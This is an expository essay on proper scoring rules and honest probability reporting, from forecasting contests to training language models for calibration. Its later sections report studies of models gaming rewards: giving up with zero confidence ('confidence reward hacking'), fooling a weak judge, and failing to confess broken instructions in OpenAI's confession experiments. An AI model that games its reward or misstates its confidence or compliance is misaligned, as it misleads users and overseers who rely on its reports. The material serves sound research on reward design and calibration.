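Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give a strict incentive for honesty if the reports and outcomes completely determine the winner. With the rivals' reports fixed, each report a forecaster could make about a single event falls into one of four groups: it wins whether or not the event happens, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. Infinitely many reports are possible, so many of them must share a group and give the forecaster the same chance of winning. The argument also holds for more events, because the number of groups grows but stays finite.

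The organiser therefore has to use chance, and each forecaster's probability of winning has to behave like a strictly proper score. Dividing her score by the total of everyone's scores doesn't work, because the total depends on the outcome and on her own report. Witkowski and colleagues instead borrow from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who pay each forecaster the difference between her own score and the average of the others' scores. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, the organiser can draw a winner with these probabilities:

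chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

The forecasters' chances of winning the prize are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster's report can't change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, even if she suspects that a rival knows the outcome.

Two forecasters have credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in an event. If the better score wins outright and both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 0.95 instead would raise her chance of winning to 80%. In the lottery, by her own credence, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95.

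The lottery rewards honest reporting, but it picks the winner almost at random. With 100 forecasters and one event, nobody can have more than a 2% chance of winning. If the prize is $10,000, a forecaster who reports 0.7 with a credence of 0.8 loses $1 in expectation. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two forecasters and one event, under mild technical conditions, no other contest that makes honest reporting strictly optimal picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

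The second design holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1, but it can do so slowly. If one of two forecasters has an average Brier score 0.04 better than the other, she wins about 52% of the lotteries, which gives her roughly a 65% chance of the prize after 100 events and 90% after 1,000. Honest reporting is the best strategy only if learning the outcome of one event would not change a forecaster's credence in another. That is plausible for separate basketball games, but much less so for questions about the same war or recession.

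### Reputation for being well informed

Many professional forecasters compete for future clients and employers instead of a prize. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) analyses forecasters who want to look talented. These forecasters predict a quantity, such as economic growth, and an honest forecast is the value the forecaster expects.

Suppose everyone initially expects growth of 2%. A forecaster's private research points to 4%, and she gives the research and the common expectation equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. Her clients will judge her by how close her research came to actual growth, since talented forecasters do more accurate research. If they assume she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she wants them to think her research pointed to 3%. She therefore forecasts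 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with that research would.

Once clients expect her to shade her forecast towards the common view, they read 2.5% as a sign that her research pointed to 4%, which gives her a reason to shade it further. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that fully honest forecasting can't be an equilibrium. When clients correctly anticipate her behaviour, her forecasts are no longer shaded towards the common view, but her concern for her reputation makes them less precise than her information would allow.

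A winner-take-all contest has the opposite effect in the same model. When there are very many forecasters, few of them will be close if growth is unusual, so a correct unusual forecast faces less competition. In equilibrium, the forecaster puts more weight on her own research than an honest forecast would and predicts growth above 3%. A reader who knows the equilibrium can infer her information from her forecast, which isn't possible when a concern for reputation has made her forecasts vague.

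Cautious forecasts are weak evidence that forecasters are following the crowd, because honest forecasts of an uncertain quantity also vary less than the quantity itself, and so understate both booms and recessions. Ottaviani and Sørensen propose a better test, which compares forecasts with their own errors (forecast minus outcome). Honest forecasts are uncorrelated with their errors. Exaggerated forecasts are positively correlated with them, because high forecasts are too high, and forecasts shaded towards the common view are negatively correlated with them. Ottaviani and Sørensen read results by the economist Eric Zitzewitz as evidence of exaggeration.

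Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, later combined reputation, contests and bias in one model, so a forecaster can have several of these motives at once. In a laboratory experiment, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had some subjects act as reporters who wanted to appear well informed to evaluators. Reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, and when the evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. Both results fit the theory, but subjects also behaved in ways that the standard theory did not predict.

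## Objectives that reward something besides accuracy

A bonus for beating a rival, a client's approval and a rater's taste for confident answers all add something to what an agent gains from its score. Let the agent maximise the expected value of

S(r, y) + λb,

where S is a strictly proper score, b is a side term and λ is its weight. Whether the side term moves the report depends on what b varies with.

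If b depends only on the outcome, like the earlier bonus for rainy days, a risk-neutral agent still does best to report her credence.

A term that is equal for all valid reports also has no effect on which valid report is best. Developers who train language models to forecast need such a term because a model may write an answer that contains no probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a model on questions about news events and gave unreadable answers a fixed score of −1 under the Brier rule and −8 under the logarithmic rule. They limited reports to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, so the worst valid logarithmic score was about −6.9. If the penalty is too mild, an invalid answer can have a better expected score than any valid one. For example, if unreadable answers scored −0.1 under the Brier rule, this would happen whenever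 the model's credence was between about 0.11 and 0.89.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to search for evidence before it forecasts. They added a format reward that is zero for valid outputs and negative for malformed answers or calls to tools that do not exist. They prove that if the best forecasts can pass all the format checks, whatever maximises the total reward also maximises the forecasting score. This assumption would fail for a credence of 0.63 if the format accepted only whole tenths.

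### How far the report moves

Now suppose that the side term is a function b(r) of the report itself. The expected score is G(r) + G′(r)(p − r), and its derivative with respect to r is G″(r)(p − r), because the two G′(r) terms cancel. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of the whole objective is zero:

G″(r)(p − r) + λb′(r) = 0, which gives r − p = λb′(r)/G″(r).

In betting terms, G″(r) is the weight m(r), the number of tickets on sale at price r. When the side term b rewards higher reports, the agent buys overpriced tickets until the expected loss on the next few equals what she gains from b by raising her report past their prices.

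When b(r) = r, λ = 0.2 and the agent's credence is 0.6, the best report under the Brier score is 0.6 + 0.2/2 = 0.70, because G″ is 2. By reporting 0.70 instead of 0.60, the agent loses 0.01 of expected score and gains 0.02 from the side term. For the logarithmic score, G″ is 1/(r(1 − r)), so the best report satisfies r − 0.6 = 0.2r(1 − r) and is about 0.65. This report is closer to the credence because the logarithmic score's G″ is at least 4 for every r.

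The shape of b determines which credences move and in which direction. These are the best reports under the Brier score for three side terms, unless they fall outside the scale:

| Side term b(r) | What it rewards | Best report | With p = 0.6, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | High reports | p + λ/2 | 0.70 |
| (r − ½)² | Reports far from one half | ½ + (p − ½)/(1 − λ) | 0.625 |
| −(r − c)² | Closeness to a figure c, here 0.3 | (p + λc)/(1 + λ) | 0.55 |

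The formula for the second side term, which rewards boldness, holds only when λ is below 1. At λ = 1 the squares cancel, and the strictly proper Brier score plus the side term equals the linear score minus a constant. The linear score is improper because it leads the agent to report 0 or 1 unless her credence is exactly one half.

Some side terms depend on both the report and the outcome. The formula still works if b′(r) is the slope the agent expects given her credence. The bonus of B dollars for beating an unpredictable rival has an expected slope of B(2p − 1). For 100 times the Brier score, G″ is 200, so the formula gives the shift of (B/200)(2p − 1) found earlier.

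If the payer multiplies the score by k, the shift becomes λb′(r)/(kG″(r)). With k = 10, the agent who reported 0.70 under the Brier score reports 0.61, and the one who reported 0.65 under the logarithmic score reports 0.605. No finite k removes the shift, because a tiny misstatement lowers the expected score in proportion to its square but raises the side term in proportion to its size. A coarse reporting scale can stop the shift, though. If the agent may report only whole percentages, moving from 60% to 61% raises the side term by 0.002 and lowers her expected score by 0.0001k, so she stays at 60% once k exceeds 20.

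### Interests that hang on a threshold

The formula assumes that b is smooth, but many interests don't vary smoothly with the report. Suppose that a council will build flood defences if an engineer reports a probability of very high water of 0.8 or more, and that her firm would get the contract. The defences don't change how high the river rises. If the contract is worth 0.01 on the scale of her Brier score, she reports honestly when her credence p is below 0.7 or at least 0.8. In between, she reports 0.8, because the expected penalty for misreporting, (0.8 − p)², is then less than 0.01.

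A council that knows what the contract is worth to the expert can deduct that amount from her pay whenever it builds. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) calls an expert's payment plus her own benefit her net score, and studies payments that make the net score proper. The expert may then have to pay the council, so the payments must meet a further condition for her to take part. If, for every credence p, her expected net score for honesty, G(p), is at least as large as her expected benefit from the resulting decision, her expected payment for an honest report is never negative. Even then, she might prefer to stay away and hope for a favourable decision. A stronger condition addresses this by making her net score for honesty at least as large as her benefit from any decision the council could take.

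Another option is to concentrate the incentives for accuracy where the temptation to misreport is strongest. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) studies several experts with an interest in the decision, and finds that they still have some incentive to misreport whenever the payer simply applies his preferred decision rule to their reports. Its adaptive-payment mechanism concentrates the incentives where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. If the council quadruples the weight of the engineer's score between 0.7 and 0.8, she misreports only when her credence is between 0.75 and 0.8. The council can lower the weight elsewhere to limit the cost.

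### Recovering the credence

A payer who can't change the incentives may still be able to work backwards. If he knows b, λ and the scoring rule, he can turn the shift formula round:

p = r − λb′(r)/G″(r).

When b and G are smooth, each report strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with only one credence. For example, under the Brier score with b(r) = r and λ = 0.2, a report of 0.70 implies a credence of 0.60.

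The method fails when several credences lead to the same report. In this example, everyone with a credence of 0.9 or more reports 1, so the payer can't tell them apart. The engineer's report of 0.8 likewise fits any credence from 0.7 to 0.8. Under the logarithmic score, a bounded side term never leads someone with a credence below 1 to report 1, because the possible loss is infinite. This gives a payer who expects to correct for a side term a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

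The payer also can't recover the agent's credence from the report without knowing λ. A Brier report of 0.70 could come from a credence of 0.70 with no side term, 0.60 with a λ of 0.2, or 0.50 with a λ of 0.4. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) makes the general point that any report could come from a belief above or below it. So a payer who knows nothing about the agent's interests can't tell even the direction of the distortion.

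Past outcomes alone don't reveal how far a forecaster's reports depart from her credences. Suppose that the event happened in 60% of the cases in which she reported 0.9. Replacing her future reports of 0.9 with 0.6 will make the corrected figures match the frequencies, if nothing else changes. But two different forecasters could have this record. One honestly reports an overconfident credence of 0.9. The other has a well-calibrated credence of 0.6 and reports 0.9 because of a side term with b(r) = r and λ = 0.6. Recalibration recovers the second forecaster's credence but replaces the first forecaster's credence with a better number.

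Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A decision maker may hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith, while a model's stated probabilities may not reflect whatever governs its decisions. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether it will rain, but a recalibrated forecast can't show whether a model is misreporting.

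Recalibrated probabilities can also fail to match the observed frequencies if the correction has the wrong functional form. For language models, the usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a T of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75. It never moves a probability across one half, so it can't turn a report of 0.55 back into a credence of 0.45. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes adjusting the model and its calibration together, with one objective that suppresses overconfidence and another that preserves the model's ability to tell the answers apart.

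### A KL penalty pulls reports towards the old ones

The KL penalty is a side term on the whole distribution of a model's reports. With π for the trained model and π₀ for the reference model as before, and nothing else about the answers changing, the developer maximises

Σ π(r)S(r, p) − β Σ π(r) ln[π(r)/π₀(r)],

subject to the probabilities π(r) summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation for any reward. Add a multiplier μ for the constraint and differentiate with respect to each π(r):

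S(r, p) − β{ln[π(r)/π₀(r)] + 1} + μ = 0.

Solving for π(r) gives

π(r) ∝ π₀(r) exp[S(r, p)/β].

Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that control theorists derived related results in 2005 and 2007, and that language model researchers later rediscovered them largely independently. In the earlier example with two possible confidences, the formula gives the 38% share of "70%" answers when β is 0.1.

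Under the Brier score, exp[S(r, p)/β] is proportional to exp[−(r − p)²/β], a bell curve centred on p with variance β/2. Suppose that the reference model's reports are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, that β is 0.05 and that p is 0.9. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the product of the two curves is another bell curve. Its mean weights each centre by one over its variance, 25 for the reference and 40 for the score:

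(25 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.9)/(25 + 40) ≈ 0.75.

The mean report is 0.56 when β is 0.5 and 0.88 when β is 0.005. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so scaling up the score again shrinks the distortion without removing it. Adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the question does not affect the reports.

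A developer who knows β and the reference distribution can work out p from the mean of many sampled reports. A single report is much less informative, because the trained model's reports have a standard deviation of 0.12.

Real reference distributions are lumpier than a bell curve. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), uncalibrated base models mostly state a few confidence values. Suppose that a reference model writes "90%" in 60% of its answers, "95%" in 30%, "100%" in 9% and "60%" in 1%. If p is 0.6 and β is 0.05, the optimal model writes "60%" in 7% of its answers and "90%" in 71%. If β is 0.01 instead, it writes "60%" in 99% of its answers. The paper's remedy is to train the model on a better spread of confidences before reinforcement learning begins.

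Turtel and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it would have made the model trade forecast quality against closeness to the reference model. They left out a common rescaling of rewards for similar reasons. Omitting the penalty is easier when the reward scores forecasts against real events than when it comes from a model of human preferences, which a language model can learn to exploit.

### Training on human preferences

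In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Neither method scores a stated confidence against the truth unless a developer adds a term that does so.

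If raters simply favour higher confidence, G″ is zero, and only the KL penalty keeps the report away from 1. With a reward of 0.2r, a β of 0.05 and the bell-shaped reference distribution above, the mean report rises from 0.50 to 0.66 whatever the value of p, so the rise carries no information about how likely the answer is to be right.

Early evidence came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts, models trained only on next-word prediction are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but later training worsens calibration even when accuracy improves. That finding concerned the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) examined verbalised confidence instead and found that models' stated confidences were spread across the scale before preference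 training and clustered near the top afterwards.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words that stress certainty 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. The answers human raters chose also showed an aversion to hedges but no preference for stressed certainty. An added reward term like this favours plain assertion, which readers tend to take as confident, but doesn't rise steadily with confidence.

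Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, most of them close to the best available, on answers that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

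Fein and colleagues then removed the part of each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. Afterwards, the models tended to favour direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. A similar correction for stated confidence levels, applied at full strength, raised the correlation between the level a model favoured and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in one case but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. So a reward model's response to confidence can contain useful information as well as bias, and subtracting a fixed bonus for confidence may remove both.

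In the same study, when a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions that they ranked correctly without the suggestion. For a stated probability, this bias would work like the reward for closeness to a figure c, where c is the probability the user seems to believe. Fein and colleagues did not train language models on these rewards, so their results show the incentive but not how strongly a language model would respond to it.

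Several recent experiments did train models. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with one of these reward models and penalized it for every token it wrote. Between no penalty and the highest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, mean stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The chance that a right answer carried a higher confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 0.72 to 0.65. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. Without the penalty, preference training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so a biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident language model.

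Training may worsen calibration even when human raters' taste for confidence plays no part. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in different ways on the same data. Its DPO pairs used the training labels as preferred answers and random wrong labels or empty text as rejected ones, so they didn't reflect any rater's preference for confidence. DPO and reinforcement learning still made calibration worse, while ordinary supervised training produced well-calibrated confidence. Supervised training maximises the right answer's logarithmic score, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whether or not the evidence justifies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) recounts a related explanation called preference collapse, in which a model trained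 towards the preferred answer neglects alternatives that might be correct.

*Forward versus Backward* (2026) tested a model on checking its own reasoning. The model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, and 44.7% or 46.3% after, depending on the version of DPO used. The trained models were also more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

The evidence on stated probabilities is mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites a 2023 finding that RLHF worsened the calibration of models' internal probabilities but improved the calibration of the confidences they wrote out. The bias of reward models against hedging is fairly well established, but its effect on a written percentage seems to depend on the model, the other terms in the reward and the model's initial confidence.

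### Scoring the report in a separate channel

A developer may have good reasons to reward clarity, brevity and helpfulness in an answer, and can do so while keeping these terms out of the reward for the report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a further message prompts it to write a "confession", a report on whether the answer followed each of its instructions and where the model was unsure. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault in the confession doesn't reduce the model's reward.

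Four of the OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards callers for turning themselves in and also lets them keep the gains from the offence. In the shift formula, the design sets λ to zero for the confession but leaves the side terms on the answer.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, it failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour.

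In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and confession rewards. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, which became less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate during the same training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. This suggests that admitting a trick was an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a second trick.

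OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited computation and data. It attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, the model was honestly reporting mistaken beliefs in those cases, but a missed confession looks the same from outside whether the model was confused or concealing something.

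The confession reward isn't a proper score either, because it is assigned without knowing whether the model really complied. The judge rewards accounts that are complete and backed by evidence, and the method relies on true accounts being easier to produce than convincing false ones. A judge that favored qualities such as contrition or confidence would again be rewarding something besides accuracy. The same network also writes both the answers and the confessions, so habits it learns from the reward for answers may carry over to its confessions.

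A developer could use the same design for probabilities. The model would answer first and then, on request, state the probability that its answer is correct, and the developer would use a Brier score to train only that second output. If the score trained the answer too, the model could sometimes score better by choosing a different answer, which is a problem for rewards that combine the two. Any KL penalty on the second output would still pull the probability towards what the reference model tends to state. It is also harder to keep the two outputs separate in a product that shows them together, because a developer who trains on users' ratings of the whole response is again rewarding the probability for how it reads.

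## Rewarding a correct answer and an honest confidence together

A developer who wants a model to answer correctly and state how likely its answer is to be right will probably start with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states. A guess stated with 99% confidence gets the same reward as the same guess stated with 5%, so this reward does not train the model to state any particular confidence.

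The developer can add a proper score for the stated confidence r, with y = 1 if the answer is right. Like the rain forecaster's bonus for rainy days, the reward for correctness doesn't change the best report. But the forecaster can't affect the weather, whereas the model affects p by choosing its answer. It can always lower p by writing something it knows is wrong, though it can't always raise it.

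With an honest report, the best expected reward is

- p − p(1 − p) = p² for correctness plus the Brier score,
- p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p for correctness plus twice the Brier score,
- p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for correctness plus the logarithmic score, which is p minus what information theorists call the entropy.

A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 in all three cases. It gets nothing for correctness and has a perfect score for its confidence.

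| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the first reward, an honest attempt always beats giving up. Under the second, the model does better by giving up whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, and under the third whenever the chance is below about 65%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. With a Brier or logarithmic score and no reward for correctness, the model does best by giving up on every question it isn't certain of.

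### Correctness plus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward that adds a Brier score term to correctness, a method called RLCR. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, without a KL penalty, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one supplied passage. They removed one of the two necessary passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

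The table shows results on HotpotQA questions that include all the necessary passages, along with averages over six other datasets. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers, grouped by stated confidence.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
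| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness + log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. The error was still large on unfamiliar datasets. A model trained first for correctness and then on the Brier score alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless.

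On mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.7%. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, also reached 0.10, but running two models takes more compute.

The improvement came mostly from the reward, though the written analysis also helped a little. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidences in mutually exclusive answers. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets, so the model's confidences there were incoherent as well as too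 high.

Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test the danger of the logarithmic score. The model sees between zero and five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and must predict the next draw. It may also answer −1, which is always wrong, with confidence 0. After training on 10,000 examples, the model rewarded for correctness plus the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic score answered −1 almost every time and had 0% accuracy.

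That was the best policy for its reward. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, then even after five identical draws, the chance that the next draw will be the same is only 60%, below the 65% needed to make an attempt worthwhile.

Damani and colleagues saw no such collapse with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA. But their test questions included all the necessary passages, so they were unlikely to reveal a model that gives up only when evidence is missing.

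### Which rewards are safe

Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues look for pairs with three properties. A higher confidence should never lower the reward for a right answer or raise the reward for a wrong one, an honest confidence should be a best report, and the best expected reward should never fall as the chance of being right rises. They assume that f and g have continuous derivatives and that each question has a fixed set of right answers. They prove that a pair has all three properties exactly when it meets these conditions, written here with the betting weight m:

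1. f′(r)/(1 − r) and −g′(r)/r are the same function, m(r).
2. m(r) is never negative.
3. f(0) ≥ g(0), using the limits as r approaches 0 if necessary.

If m is positive everywhere, the honest confidence is the only best report, and a better chance of being right always earns more.

The first two conditions restate Schervish's representation of proper scores as bets. The first sets the price of each ticket, and the second rules out a negative number of tickets. Together they amount to propriety, and Tan and colleagues show that the first of their own three properties follows from propriety.

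The third condition ensures that an agent can't increase its expected reward by giving up. The expected reward for honestly reporting confidence p is G(p). Its slope is f(p) − g(p), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. G is convex, so its slope never decreases. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidence 0, the slope is therefore never negative, and G never falls as confidence rises.

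When the reward is correctness plus the Brier score, f(0) and g(0) are both 0, so the condition is only just met. Doubling the Brier score makes f(0) equal to −1, and with the logarithmic score f(r) goes to minus infinity as r approaches 0.

Damani and colleagues had already found the equivalent condition for rewards that add a fixed amount λ for correctness to a proper score. At every confidence level, λ must be at least the score for a wrong answer minus the score for a right one. A λ of 1 is enough for the Brier score, but no finite λ is enough for the logarithmic score. A large λ still makes the problem small for the logarithmic score. If λ is 10 instead of 1, giving up has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 0.0001.

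The developer can also set a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues divided the logarithmic score by ln 202 and allowed no confidence below 1/202. A right answer at that minimum confidence then scores 1 − 1 = 0, slightly more than a wrong answer at the same confidence.

But the score doesn't have to be bounded. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1, yet the reward is safe because a right answer at confidence 0 still earns 0. The logarithmic score encourages giving up because it penalises right answers with low confidence so heavily.

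*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the combined reward to models that list several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward adds up the correct answers but averages the Brier penalties, so with three answers each penalty has a third of its usual weight, well within the limit. On a medical dataset, a model trained with this reward named more correct diagnoses per case than one trained to give single answers, but its first choice was right less often (43% compared with 55%).

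### Giving up in practice

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with these rewards on two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA, both intact and with two randomly chosen passages removed. The table gives percentage accuracy at some of the difficulty levels.

| Training reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, passages removed, easy | HotpotQA, passages removed, hard | HotpotQA, complete |
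|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Log or Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness + log/ln 202 | 31.4 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |

On HotpotQA with passages removed, doubling the Brier score lowered accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, relative to training on correctness alone. The logarithmic score lowered it by 68% and 90%. These results match the theory, which predicts that the model will give up mostly where it is likely to fail, and more often under the reward with the higher threshold. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

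A developer could easily miss this kind of failure. Average accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones, and giving up improves measured calibration.

The incentive alone doesn't determine what a model learns. On hard BigMath questions, the model was right only about a third of the time, yet doubling the Brier score in the reward barely reduced its accuracy. On DeepMath, the same reward led to complete collapse. A model that gives up early earns nothing from learning to solve the problems, which may explain why a model that starts weak can stay weak. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

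A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. The reward that gives r, the stated confidence, for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath questions from 53.1% to 33.1%, while the other safe rewards stayed within four points of training on correctness alone. One reason may be that it gives so little extra reward for solving a hard problem. At a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer scores only 0.11 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.20 under correctness plus the Brier score and 1 under correctness alone. The developer could widen the gap by raising the fixed reward for correctness, which doesn't change the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward.

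The choice among safe rewards also affected whether the models' confidences erred high or low. Suppose the reward gives r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time then loses 0.13 in expected reward by reporting 0.9 but only 0.05 by reporting 0.5, because the weight m(r) rises with r. A model that hasn't yet learned its exact chance of success therefore does better to err low. Rewards whose weight falls with r have the opposite effect.

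Across the datasets and three models, training with heavier penalties for overconfidence generally led to less overconfidence, except in one model that often broke the answer format. The same report maximises the expected value of every strictly proper reward, so these differences reflect how training falls short of that report. Training on correctness alone, which doesn't penalise overconfidence, produced the most overconfident models.

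### A penalty set by a threshold

An exam can discourage guessing without asking for a confidence. As Tan and colleagues describe it, a rule proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering has an expected value of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure.

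A single threshold shows only whether the model's credence is above or below t. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a related reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. When they later asked the model for its confidence on HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.31, ten times that of the model rewarded with correctness plus the Brier score.

Averaging over thresholds gives the model a reason to state its exact credence. Suppose that the model reports r before the developer draws a threshold at random. Its answer counts if t is below r, and otherwise it abstains. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the average rewards for right and wrong answers are

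f(r) = ∫ w(t) dt and g(r) = −∫ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt, both taken over t from 0 to r.

In betting terms, accepting the threshold t means buying w(t)/(1 − t) tickets at price t, each of which pays 1 if the answer is correct. For a model with credence p, the expected gain is positive when t is below p and negative when t is above p, so the model should report p. Giving up can't beat an honest attempt, because an honest report accepts only the thresholds with a positive expected gain and gets 0 at the rest.

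With equal weight on all thresholds, the average reward is r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, the pair that did badly on DeepMath. The weight 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, gives 1 − (1 − r)² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one, which is correctness plus the Brier score. Tan and colleagues credit the averaging to two earlier papers. They prove that every safe pair of rewards is an average of this kind plus two constants, with the constant for right answers at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

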